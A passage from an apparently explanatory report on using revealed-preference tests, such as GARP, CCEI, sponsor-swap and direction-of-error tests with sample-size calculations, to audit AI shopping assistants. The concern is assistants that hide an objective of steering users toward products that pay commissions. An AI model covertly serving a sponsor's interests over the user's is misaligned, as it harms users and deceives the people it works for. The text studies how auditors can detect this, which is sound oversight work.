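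According to Armstrong and Mindermann, choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify the objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. By this measure, any explanation is about as simple as one that pairs the opposite goal with a planner that does the opposite, since the reversal takes only two changes of sign. Explanations by habit are among the simplest. They also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible account of human goals is much more complicated, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

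They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that observation alone cannot supply them. The tests described so far already contain such assumptions. The Luce rule and the method of Yamin and colleagues are both based on the assumption that an agent is more likely to choose options that serve its goals better. This excludes the assistant that has the goal of helping but always does the opposite. An auditor who makes the same assumption can estimate a goal, but the estimate depends on that assumption.

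The argument about simplicity is also weaker for commissions than for human values, because human goals may take a long program to describe, while a list of commissions is short. In the example, the errors of a helpful but perverse assistant were easy to describe only because the commissions exactly reversed the user's ranking. If the commissions followed an unrelated order, explaining the recommendations as failed attempts to serve the user would require a long list of particular mistakes. Ten laptops have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so honest mistakes would be very unlikely to reproduce the order of the commissions by chance. The sponsor's influence would then be a simpler explanation than honest error, though simplicity still couldn't rule out habit.

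An auditor also does not always need to separate goals from reasoning. If the user prefers A and the assistant repeatedly recommends B, despite having read the menu correctly and having accurate information about both, the user is worse off whatever the reason. A company might reasonably have to correct the problem without proof of what caused it. The cause matters more for deciding whether someone acted dishonestly and for predicting what the assistant will do when commissions change.

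To investigate the cause, an auditor can run a sponsor-swap test, which keeps the user, the products and the wording the same and changes only who profits from each product. An assistant that overlooks laptop A, underestimates it or reasons badly about it should still do so after the swap. If its recommendations move with the commission, errors can explain the change only if they depend on who gets paid. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for errors like these, but for the user, an assistant that made them would be no different from one that served the sponsor. An auditor who sees only recommendations can't run the test, because it requires control over the commissions, or at least over what the assistant is told about them.

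## How many choices are needed, and from which menus

Suppose for now that an assistant makes no random errors, so it always gives the same recommendation for the same menu and instructions. One contradiction then shows that no fixed ranking produced its recommendations. The number of recommendations an auditor needs to find a contradiction depends on the kind of assistant they want to rule out. Economists have mostly studied how well the tests detect people who choose at random.

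### What a random chooser can pass

With three laptops, an assistant can respond to the four menus in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Six of these patterns are coherent, one for each possible ranking, so an assistant that picked at random would pass the coherence test 25% of the time. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, calculated how quickly this probability falls as the number of options grows.

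| Options | Menus of two or more | Possible patterns | Rationalizable patterns | Probability that a random chooser passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 26 | about 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 120 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 57 | about 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 720 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The probability falls so fast because a long list contains many short ones. Twelve laptops divide into four groups of three. A random chooser is consistent within any one group 25% of the time, but within all four only 0.4% of the time, even before the auditor tries menus that mix the groups. Giarlotta and colleagues use this argument to prove a more general result. If a model of choice rules out at least some patterns, and if whenever it fits the choices from a set of options it also fits the choices from every smaller set within it, then the share of patterns it can explain goes to zero as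 options are added. The result covers many models of imperfect choosers, including one in which the chooser overlooks some of the options.

These figures apply only when there is a recommendation from every menu. *The number of boundedly rational choices on four elements* notes that experimenters rarely observe that many choices. When some menus are missing, which menus are observed can matter more than how many, as an example with four laptops shows.

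| Menus offered | Number of menus | Probability that a random chooser passes |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 2 | 100% |
| A against each of the others | 3 | 100% |
| All six pairs | 6 | 37.5% |
| All six pairs and the full menu | 7 | 9.4% |
| All menus | 11 | 0.12% |

In the second row, any set of recommendations places some laptops above A and the rest below it, so no contradiction is possible. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call this a star design and show that it has the same weakness with choice probabilities, because some set of utilities generates any such probabilities under the Luce rule. Star designs are common in experimental economics and psychology. To make the rule testable, the experimenter must add a menu that closes a loop, such as {B, C}.

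The loop can also pass through larger menus. Suppose an auditor has recommendations from {A, B, C}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {C, D}. No two of these menus share two laptops, so the auditor can't check directly whether the odds for a pair stay the same. But if the assistant recommends A over D more often than B over D, then under the Luce rule A must have a higher utility than B, and the assistant should recommend A more often than B from {A, B, C}. If it recommends B more often, it violates the rule.

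### Random choice on budgets

For budget data, *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) provides the usual benchmark, an imaginary consumer who picks a random point on each budget line. The power of the test is the probability that this consumer violates GARP.

The earlier example, in which a chooser spends 10 at prices (1, 2) and then 10 at prices (2, 1), has little power by this measure. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ units of each good. A violation requires each purchase to be affordable on the other occasion, so the first purchase must include at least 3⅓ units of the second good, out of a possible 5, and the second purchase must include at least 3⅓ units of the first good. Random purchases meet each condition a third of the time, so they violate GARP only one time in nine.

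If two budget lines don't cross, the test has zero power. One budget then lies entirely inside the other, as when a consumer's income rises and prices stay the same. After the raise she could afford her old purchase, but before it she could not have afforded her new one. Her choices can therefore reveal a preference for the new purchase over the old one but not the reverse, so they can't form a loop.

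Even when budgets cross, they may cross where nobody chooses. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, studied this problem with two experiments, one on sharing money with another person and one on gambles. They compared the subjects with the usual kind of random consumers, and with consumers whose random choices centered on the subjects' average purchase from each budget.

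| Experiment | Random consumers who violated GARP | Random consumers centered on the average purchase who violated it | Real subjects who violated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing money | 75% | 44% | 9% |
| Gambles | 91% | 86% | 44% |

They also built artificial subjects by taking each purchase from a randomly selected real subject. In an example with two budgets and two people, Bronars's method gave a power of about 12%, while the artificial subjects gave 25% or 0%, depending on what the two people had bought. People who favor a good on one budget usually favor it on others, so mixing everyone's purchases exaggerates how erratic a person could be. A refined version therefore draws mostly from subjects who made similar choices on the other budgets. An auditor could build a similar benchmark from the recommendations of several assistants, which would be more realistic than an assistant that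 picks laptops at random.

In *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, Hjertstrand (2021) examines how the tests' power changes with the share of spending that consumers allocate at random.

### Giving credit for a demanding test

Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, point out that when choices pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or its conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes." To separate the two, they use a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten analyzed. Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, defines it as

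m = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that fit the theory and a, the area, is the share of all possible outcomes that would have fitted. A score near 1 means that a demanding theory fits almost everyone. A score of 0 means that the theory does no better than its area alone would predict.

In revealed preference studies, the area is usually the probability that a random chooser passes. Subtracting it from the subjects' pass rate gives a score of 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for the experiment on sharing money and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for the one on gambles. The gambles test was harder to pass at random, but it scores lower because real subjects failed it much more often. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change assessments of how well economic theory performs.

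By this measure, an auditor also learns little from explaining recommendations with several rankings. The user's ranking plus some other ranking fits 20 of the 24 patterns for three laptops, so this explanation can't score above 0.17 even if it fits every assistant. With enough rankings to fit every pattern, the score is zero. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) adds that, even with three options, the same two rankings can explain quite different sets of choices.

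### Power against a consistent sponsor

None of these figures is the probability of detecting a hidden objective. If an auditor offers an assistant all 45 pairs from a list of ten laptops, random choices would be consistent about one time in ten million, so the coherence test has almost perfect power by Bronars's standard. But an assistant that ranked the laptops by fixed commissions would pass with any set of menus, so the test has no power to detect it.

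*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) lets us state the same point in terms of sample size. It replaces the random chooser with one that departs from utility maximization by at least a given amount, and works out how many purchases would reveal the departure. It assumes that prices and incomes vary at random and that purchases respond smoothly to them. With enough purchases, any smooth rule that fits them all is very likely to be close to the rule the chooser follows. If every utility-maximizing rule is far from that one, then very likely none will fit the data and the chooser will fail the test.

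In simulations with four goods, detecting small departures from utility maximization with 90% probability required large samples, while large departures required small to moderate ones. But an assistant that maximizes the sponsor's utility function doesn't depart from utility maximization at all, so the test can't detect it with a sample of any size.

The same theorem applies to any narrower standard that has an exact test. For example, an auditor could use the user's own utility function as the standard. The sponsor's assistant would then be some distance from that standard, so a finite number of purchases would be enough to expose it. Narrower standards can also need less data. In the simulations, tests for expected utility, the usual theory of choice under risk, detected small departures with far fewer purchases than the GARP test did.

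Gauthier and colleagues quote Adams and Crawford's complaint that economists have "no obvious benchmark" for irrational behavior, because people can be irrational in so many ways. An auditor who suspects a particular sponsor, however, can use that sponsor's interests as a benchmark.

### Menus on which the user and the sponsor disagree

When the user has given a full ranking, a recommendation can expose a hidden objective only if the user and the sponsor would choose differently from that menu. Such menus may be rare. Suppose the sponsor's ranking of ten laptops matches the user's except that two adjacent laptops are swapped. The two rankings differ on only 1 of the 45 possible pairs. If the auditor picks 50 pairs at random, allowing repeats, the probability of including that pair is 1 − (44/45)⁵⁰, or about 67%. In the other third of audits, the assistant recommends the user's preferred laptop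 all 50 times and passes.

| How the sponsor's ranking differs from the user's | Pairs affected | Probability that 50 random pairs include one | Random pairs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbors swapped | 1 of 45 | 67% | 134 |
| Fifth laptop moved to first | 4 of 45 | 99% | 33 |
| Last laptop moved to first | 9 of 45 | over 99.9% | 14 |
| Order reversed | 45 of 45 | 100% | 1 |

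Random selection is inefficient here. An auditor who offered each pair once would be certain to find the swap within 45 questions, and one who guessed the right pair would need only one.

Longer menus help only with swaps near the top of the ranking. If the two swapped laptops are the user's first and second choices, the swap affects every menu that contains both, which is 256 of the 1,013 menus of two or more. If they are her ninth and tenth choices, it affects only the menu of just those two, because every other menu includes a laptop that she and the sponsor both rank higher. A single question about the full list of ten reveals only whether the assistant changed the user's first choice.

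The star design becomes useful if the auditor suspects that the sponsor is promoting one particular laptop. Every affected pair would include that laptop, so the auditor can cover them all with nine questions, comparing it with each of the other nine laptops. These questions can't be used to test coherence, because no assistant could fail a coherence test on them.

### Near-ties

Among the pairs on which the two sides disagree, some need a much stronger bias than others before the recommendation changes. Suppose the assistant adds w times the commission to each laptop's dollar value to the user. It recommends B over A, against the user's interest, if

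w × (commission on B − commission on A) > value of A − value of B.

The table uses the values and commissions from the earlier example, in which A, B and C are worth $900, $850 and $700 to the user and pay commissions of $0, $80 and $60.

| User's preference | Her loss if steered | Extra commission from steering | Weight w needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | $50 | $80 | above 0.63 |
| A over C | $200 | $60 | above 3.33 |
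| B over C | $150 | −$20 | none is enough |

An assistant that counted each dollar of commission as 50 cents would pass on all three pairs. To catch it, the auditor should look for near-ties, in which the user slightly prefers the laptop that earns the sponsor less. The auditor can create one by discounting B by $45, which makes it worth $895 to the user. Counting each dollar of commission as just over 6 cents is then enough to change the recommendation.

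The auditor can also measure the bias by varying the discount. An assistant that gives commissions a weight of 0.5 adds $40 to B's score, so it switches to B once the difference in value to the user falls below $40. If the auditor knows the switching point is between $0 and $80, seven questions that each halve the remaining range will locate it to within a dollar.

A small honest mistake can change the recommendation on a near-tie, just as a small bias can. An assistant that undervalued A by $10 because it underestimated A's battery life would also recommend B when A was really worth $5 more to the user. The user's statements may not be accurate to $5 either. And a changed recommendation on a near-tie does her very little harm, so an auditor who wants to know how much harm the assistant does also needs pairs with larger differences.

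### The sponsor-swap test

To run the sponsor-swap test on a pair of laptops, the auditor asks about them twice, once with the commission on A and once with an equal commission on B. Honest mistakes should be the same in both versions, so the auditor doesn't need to model the user's utility or know which laptop is better for her. The test also works when she has no settled preference between them. The swap makes a steady bias toward the sponsored laptop show up as inconsistent choices. If the assistant recommends A in one version and B in the other, no fixed ranking of the laptops can explain both choices from the same menu.

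The auditor still needs near-ties, but now the two laptops must be close in the assistant's own estimates. If the assistant adds w times the commission to its estimate of a laptop, the commission can change its recommendation only when the two estimates differ by less than that amount. An $80 commission with a weight of 1 changes the recommendation between A and B, which differ by $50, but not between A and C, which differ by $200. An unchanged recommendation is therefore weak evidence of loyalty unless the auditor has tried pairs that the assistant considers close. The auditor can look for such pairs using a third version with no commission, adjusting a discount until the assistant is about to switch.

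The test can miss a beneficiary that the auditor didn't think of. Suppose the auditor swaps commissions between two manufacturers, but the assistant favors whichever laptop ships from its operator's own warehouse. Both versions produce the same recommendation, so the assistant passes. The auditor can widen the search by varying the manufacturer, seller, warehouse and lender together. Two possibilities for each make 16 versions, and the auditor can check each interest by comparing the eight versions that have one possibility with the eight that have the other. This still covers only the interests the auditor thought to include. An assistant that encouraged people to buy laptops they didn't need would pass all 16 versions unless the menu included "keep the old one".

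The swap must also change whatever causes the bias. If the operator states the commissions in the assistant's instructions, the auditor can exchange them there. If the developer trained the model to favor a brand, changing the stated commissions may have no effect. The auditor would then have to exchange the brand names on otherwise identical laptops, but brand can be a legitimate reason to prefer one laptop over another.

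A changed recommendation can also have an innocent explanation. The user may care who profits, for instance because she wants to support independent shops. The auditor can rule this out by inventing a user who says she doesn't care who earns the money. Or the assistant may treat a high commission as a sign that a product is hard to sell. In that case it would move away from the laptop with the high commission, so the direction of the change helps the auditor test this explanation.

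### Audits and logs of ordinary use

All these designs require the auditor to choose the questions. Logs of real conversations are easier to collect in bulk, but they usually lack much of what the tests need.

| | In an audit | In typical logs |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | The auditor sets it | The log may omit options the assistant considered but didn't mention |
| User's preferences | The auditor can state them in full | Users state a few, and each user has different ones |
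| Repeated choices | As many as the auditor wants | Few for any one user |
| Near-ties | The auditor can create them | They occur by chance |
| Commissions | The auditor may be able to swap them | They may change rarely, and together with prices |

The closest comparison between the two kinds of data comes from human shoppers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* Each customer made 22 investment choices in an experiment where everyone faced the same budgets. The researchers also had 24 months of the same customers' grocery shopping records.

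To test the shopping records, Chen and colleagues had to make assumptions that the experiment didn't require. They added up each month's purchases, averaged the prices, and assumed that preferences between meat and vegetables didn't depend on what else the customer bought. They could use only customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in all 24 months.

The experimental and supermarket data look equally good on consistency and power. The average CCEI, a 0-to-1 score for consistency, was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Random choices rarely scored above 0.9 in either setting, so both tests had high power by Bronars's standard.

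A stricter test, from *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), treats a consumer's choices as random until the data show otherwise. It keeps the budgets fixed and shuffles the consumer's spending shares among them many times. Consumers count as approximate utility maximizers only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions score higher than their real choices. Chen and colleagues found that 77% of the customers met this standard in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. For most customers, then, a high score from the shopping records was not evidence of consistent preferences, because at least 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher.

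The customers' scores in the two settings were also uncorrelated. If the same is true of AI assistants, an assistant's consistency in an audit would be a poor predictor of its consistency in ordinary use.

Logs can also contain no informative menus. Andreoni and colleagues cite earlier work which found that GARP may be a weak test on annual household data, because incomes grow while relative prices hardly change, so the budgets seldom cross. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Gauthier and colleagues prove a guarantee with a similar limit, since it measures a departure by its average size over the sampled situations. An assistant that steered users badly in one unusual situation would count as nearly loyal if that situation was rare in the logs, and would go undetected if it never appeared in them.

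Logs are most useful when a commission changes while everything else stays the same. If the commission on a laptop rises on a known date, an investigator can compare the recommendations before and after, which amounts to a sponsor-swap test on real users. The investigator needs the company's payment records, which a regulator may be able to obtain but an outside researcher usually can't. The laptop's price and stock must also stay the same on that date, but companies often raise commissions as part of a promotion that also changes the price.

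## Separating a hidden objective from random error

Real assistants make random errors. Suppose an honest assistant follows the user's ranking but slips on 2% of menus. In an audit of 30 menus, the probability that it departs from the ranking at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With 150 menus, the probability rises to about 95%. If a single departure counts as a failure, a longer audit makes an honest assistant more likely to fail.

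The tests described so far don't allow for error, because the choices either fit or don't. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, objects that exact optimization is implausible to begin with, and that with enough data the tests will reject even a chooser who comes very close to it. An auditor can instead measure how large the departures from exact optimization are, or calculate how often error alone would produce them. Economists have mostly taken the first approach.

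### Measures of distance from consistency

In the first budget example, a chooser bought bundle (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and bundle (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the chosen bundle cost 10 and the other cost 8, so the purchases violate GARP. Five indices measure the size of the violation in different ways.

The CCEI shrinks both budgets by the same fraction until the loop disappears, here at 8/10, or 0.8, of their original size. The Varian index allows a different reduction for each purchase and uses the smallest overall adjustment that removes the loop. Here, shrinking one budget by 20% is enough, and taking the root mean square over the two purchases, as Halevy and colleagues do, gives 14.1%. The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, here one out of two.

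The money pump index is the profit a trader could make from the inconsistency. Chen and colleagues explain that the trader buys each bundle at the prices where it is cheap and sells it to the chooser at the prices where the chooser bought it. In the example, the trader pays 8 for each bundle and receives 10, a profit of 4 on sales of 20. The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of ignoring enough revealed preferences to remove every loop, divided by total spending. In the example, ignoring one of the two preferences costs 2 out of 20.

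The table compares these results with two variations. In one, the chooser also buys (5, 5) eight times at prices (1, 1), which adds no loops. In the other, the second purchase is (6, 2) instead of (4, 2). This new bundle costs 14 and would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices.

| Index | Two purchases | With eight consistent purchases added | With (6, 2) as the second purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
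| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Varian index (0% is consistent) | 14.1% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Houtman-Maks index | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Money pump index, average per loop | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Minimum cost index | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The CCEI and the average money pump measure how severe the violations are, and they don't change when most of the purchases are consistent. The other three measures also reflect how common the violations are. An auditor who expects occasional slips needs to know both how severe and how common the violations are.

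The last column shows a known flaw in the CCEI. The purchases violate GARP, but even a tiny reduction in the first budget removes the loop, so the score is perfect. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that many standard indices can give inconsistent data a perfect score, although it describes them as "essentially accurate." Andrews points out that money pump indices avoid this problem but can change abruptly. If (6, 2) had cost slightly more than 10 at the first prices, there would have been no loop, and the money pump would have been zero instead of 25%. Andrews also proves that if the chooser always spends the whole budget, drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents false perfect scores with probability one.

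When an assistant recommends one laptop from a menu, there are no budgets to shrink, so only the Houtman-Maks index applies directly. Its weakness, which Varian (1990) describes in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, is that it ignores how badly a discarded choice violates the condition. A recommendation that costs the user $5 therefore counts as much as one that costs her $500.

### Why 0.95 is a convention

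Researchers often treat a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to consistent. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) agree with Echenique that a score of 0.95 means the chooser wastes no more than 5% under some utility function. They add that under every well-behaved utility function, the chooser could have saved almost 5% on at least one purchase. The score therefore depends on the worst purchase. Echenique cites evidence that low scores often come from a single observation.

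The 95% cut-off goes back to Varian, who chose it "perhaps for sentimental reasons." He was analysing purchases by 38 long-term patients in a psychiatric hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled prices. Nine patients violated GARP, but only 14 of the weekly purchases were less than fully efficient, and only five fell below 95%. The experimenters had noted that a one-token error could explain the violation for at least five of the patients.

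A CCEI of 0.95 is a fraction of a budget. It resembles the 5% significance level, but a significance level is the probability of rejecting a hypothesis when it is true, and calculating it requires a model of how errors arise. Suppose an honest assistant badly misreads the prices in 1% of its purchases, and each such error pushes the score below 0.95. The assistant would then fail the cut-off in 18% of audits with 20 purchases and in 63% of audits with 100.

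The score also depends on which budgets the auditor picks. Echenique describes a chooser who spends 98% of the money on the second of three goods, then 98% on the third. If prices are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), the CCEI is about 0.2. If the second set of prices is instead (0.1, 1, 1), the same change in preferences produces no violation. The usual check on a test's power, which simulates random choices, would not distinguish the two designs.

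Varian preferred measuring the size of a violation to testing its significance, because a violation can be statistically significant but too small to matter. This is fair for consumers, and an auditor who wants to know how much users lose by relying on an assistant should also report the size of the loss. But an auditor who suspects a hidden objective wants to know what caused the violation, and even a small loss can be evidence if random error is unlikely to have produced it.

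### Tests that allow for error

The simplest test rejects an assistant that departs from the user's ranking too many times. An honest assistant that errs independently on 2% of menus makes two or more departures in 12% of 30-menu audits, and three or more in 2.2%. Rejecting only assistants with three or more departures therefore fails few honest ones, but it also lowers the test's power. An assistant that departs on 10% of menus is rejected in only 59% of audits.

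This approach needs the user's ranking and an estimate of the honest error rate. Economists who have neither must model the error another way. In 1985 Varian proposed finding the smallest change to the recorded purchases that would make them satisfy GARP. If the errors needed are larger than chance would plausibly produce, the test rejects the hypothesis that the true purchases satisfy GARP. But the researcher has to know the distribution of the errors to judge what chance would produce.

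Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, require only that errors average out to zero in a way that suits the data, such as consumers reporting their total spending correctly on average. They reanalyzed a well-known experiment in which the exact test rejects utility maximization for most subjects. They could no longer reject it when they allowed for subjects misperceiving prices, but they rejected it strongly when they allowed only for trembling-hand errors, in which a subject knows what to buy but enters it incorrectly. An auditor's verdict on an AI assistant could likewise depend on which kind of error the auditor considers possible, since the assistant might misread a price or name the wrong product after reading everything correctly.

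Other tests use choice frequencies. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test whether these frequencies could come from a mixture of rational choosers. In the two-budget example, a rational chooser may buy a bundle from the part of one budget line that lies inside the other budget, but cannot do so on both occasions. In a mixture of such choosers, the share who do this on the first budget and the share who do it on the second can therefore add up to at most 100%.

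Sampling error can push the observed total above that limit. Suppose an assistant faces each budget 100 times and the shares are 54% and 52%. The total of 106% exceeds the limit, but its standard error (the typical size of its random variation) is about 7 points, so this is weak evidence. With 1,000 answers on each budget, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the same total would be convincing. Kitamura and Stoye developed a version of this test for many budgets and goods and applied it to British household spending. The estimated frequencies violated the rules, but not by a statistically significant amount.

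Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revealed Price Preference* that this test requires many consumers who face the same prices and spend exactly the same amount. Surveys never provide this, so Kitamura and Stoye had to estimate what people would have bought at a common level of spending. An auditor can avoid this estimation by giving the assistant the same budget every time.

The test cannot detect a hidden objective in an assistant that follows the user with a fixed probability and the sponsor otherwise. Such an assistant is a mixture of rational choosers, so it passes. Every assistant in Suleymanov's model is such a mixture, because the Luce rule can itself be written as a mixture of rankings. The test can detect an assistant that changes its behavior with the menu, such as the earlier one that pushes the sponsor's laptop only on long lists.

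Gauthier and colleagues don't separate a hidden objective from random error, because only the budgets are random in their framework. Their revealed preference tests can guarantee that a rational chooser is never rejected, but that guarantee fails once the chooser makes a mistake. They describe their theorems mainly as existence results, since applying them requires knowing how sharply the chooser's purchases can respond to prices.

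The permutation test by Cherchye and colleagues classifies a chooser as consistent only if the choices provide enough evidence for it, but an assistant that consistently served its sponsor would also pass.

### How many answers a test needs

The usual planning standard is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference in four audits out of five. Suppose an honest assistant is known to depart from the user's ranking on 5% of menus, and the auditor wants to detect one that departs on 10%. A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, has a 5% false alarm rate if the auditor rejects when the result is more than 1.645 standard errors above the honest rate. For 80% power, the expected result must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit. The number of choices needed is

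n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)²

= (0.359 + 0.252)² / 0.0025 ≈ 150.

In 150 choices, the honest assistant makes 7.5 departures on average and the sponsored one makes 15. The formula approximates the distribution of departures with a bell curve, and an exact calculation requires somewhat more choices. If the auditor has to estimate the honest rate from a version of the assistant without a sponsor, the test needs about 340 choices from each version.

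Testing for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) takes far more data. In Suleymanov's three-option example, the assistant recommends laptops A and B equally often from {A, B, C}, but in the ratio 7:8 from {A, B}. The auditor can compare A's share of the recommendations that go to A or B, which is 1/2 on the full menu and 7/15 on the pair. The difference is only 1/30. A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, uses 1.96 in place of 1.645. To compare two shares p and q, it needs

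n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers on each side. With these shares, that is

7.85 × (1/4 + 56/225) × 900 ≈ 3,520.

A third of the recommendations on the full menu go to C and don't count, so the auditor has to ask about that menu 3,520 × 3/2 = 5,280 times. With the 3,520 questions about the pair, the total is roughly 8,800.

Now suppose the auditor can compare the assistant with the user. Given A and C, the user picks A 3/4 of the time and the assistant picks it 1/2 of the time. The same formula gives

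7.85 × (3/16 + 1/4) / (1/4)² ≈ 55

choices from each. If the auditor invented the user and so knows her 3/4 exactly, 26 answers from the assistant are enough. Yet this is the pair on which the assistant's recommendations alone show no violation of IIA.

The gap widens as the assistant becomes less loyal. The table repeats both calculations with the same utilities and different levels of compliance.

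| Compliance | Answers needed to detect the IIA violation between A and B | Choices needed from each to tell the assistant from the user on {A, C} |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86,100 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 8,800 | 55 |
| 10% | 46,600 | 16 |

Of the three assistants, the one that serves the user only 10% of the time is the easiest to detect by comparing its choices with hers. But detecting it by testing for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) takes more than five times as many answers as it does at 50% compliance. A second objective does leave a detectable pattern in Suleymanov's model, but here it takes a very large number of answers to detect.

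These figures also apply only if the auditor knows which menus to check. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) study tests that must detect any violation of a given size on any of the menus. They prove that in the worst case, the number of answers needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the sum of the menu sizes. For all menus of two or more options, that sum is 9 with three options, 5,110 with ten and more than 10 million with 20, so the minimum number of answers grows exponentially with the number of options. If the auditor tests only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of options.

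Seshadri and Ugander note that Luce estimated a simple test of IIA would require thousands of observations. They also review simulations of the standard statistical tests that economists developed later. Some of these tests often rejected IIA in data that satisfied it, even with extraordinarily large samples. An auditor who used them could easily conclude that an honest assistant had a second objective.

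### The direction of the departures

Random errors should favor the sponsor about as often as they hurt it, while a hidden objective produces departures that mostly favor one beneficiary. This pattern is the most useful sign for an auditor, and a count of violations would not reveal it. Varian made a similar point about firms. If a firm would usually have earned more by making choices it made only later, the likely explanation is that its technology improved, not that it was careless.

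To check whether errors favor the sponsor, the auditor chooses pairs of laptops in which one is sponsored. The user prefers the sponsored laptop in half of the pairs and its competitor in the other half, so an honest assistant's errors should be evenly divided between the two halves. Suppose an assistant departs from the user's preferences in 20 of 400 choices. That is an ordinary error rate of 5%, so counting the errors would reveal nothing unusual. But suppose 15 of the 20 favor the sponsor. If each error were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would favor the sponsor only 2% of the time.

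An auditor can use the direction test without knowing the honest error rate. Suppose an assistant departs from the user's preference on 5% of the menus where she prefers the sponsored laptop and on 15% of those where she prefers the competitor. It departs on 10% overall, and three quarters of its departures favor the sponsor. A one-sided test needs about 23 departures, or 230 choices, to distinguish three quarters from one half. That is more than the 150 choices needed when the honest rate is known to be 5%, but fewer than the 680 needed in total when the auditor has to estimate it.

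The two halves must be equally difficult. Slips are more common when the options are nearly equal, so if the competitor is usually only slightly better in the pairs it should win, and the sponsored laptop is usually much better in the pairs it should win, random slips will tend to favor the sponsor. The auditor can prevent this by matching the differences in value, so that for each pair in which the user prefers the sponsored laptop by $20, there is another in which she prefers the competitor by $20.

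Budget choices reveal direction more efficiently because the auditor can see how far each purchase is from what the user wanted. Suppose the user wants to spend half her money on good x, and the assistant's spending on x varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the assistant spends 55% on x on average, the auditor needs about (1.645 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 25 purchases to detect the tilt with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. Under the utility function from the earlier budget example, spending 55% on x costs the user only 0.5% of her budget, so the tilt would be very hard to find by measuring her losses.

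### Honest biases with a direction

Departures in a consistent direction don't prove a hidden objective, because unintended biases also produce them. An assistant may favor well-known brands because its training data mention them more often, and those brands may also be the ones that can afford to pay commissions. Its departures would then favor the sponsors even if it had no information about commissions. A preference for the first item on the list would have the same effect if the shop listed sponsored products first. More data would make the auditor more confident that the departures had a direction, but would not show what caused it.

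Some of these biases are easy to remove. For example, the auditor can randomize the order of the list so that a preference for the first item helps every brand equally. The sponsor-swap test is more useful for biases toward the product itself, since it changes who pays the commission and leaves the product alone. The auditor looks only at the pairs where the recommendation changes, and counts how many changes are toward the laptop that now pays. If 24 recommendations change and the changes are random, about 12 should be toward that laptop. The chance of 19 or more is 0.3%, and a brand bias can't explain such a result either.

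### Repeated answers

All these calculations treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. Whether that is valid for a language model depends on how the auditor collects the answers. A language model's word choices are partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. At a temperature near zero, a model usually gives the same answer every time, so asking the same question 150 times provides little more information than asking it once.

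Suppose an auditor asks about 30 menus five times each, and the assistant never varies its answers. On six menus, it departs from the user's ranking in favor of the sponsor, so the auditor records 30 departures in the sponsor's favor and none against. Because the repeated answers are identical, these should count as only six departures, and the probability that six random departures all favor the sponsor is 1 in 64. Treating all 30 as independent would put the probability at about one in a billion.

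In less extreme cases, statisticians use a standard correction. If the auditor asks each question m times, and the answers to the same question have a correlation of r, the data are worth about

(total number of answers) / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent answers. With 150 answers, five per menu, a correlation of 0.2 leaves the equivalent of 83, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves about 33. The better use of 150 questions is usually to ask about 150 different menus.

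Suleymanov's method still requires repetition, because it uses estimates of the choice probabilities on a particular menu. The auditor then has to leave the temperature at the level ordinary users get and start a new conversation for each answer, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The results describe only that menu in that wording, and thousands of repetitions won't reveal whether a small change in wording would have changed the probabilities. An auditor who uses different wordings for the pair and the full menu could mistake the effect of the wording for a violation of IIA.

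### Many tests and small tilts

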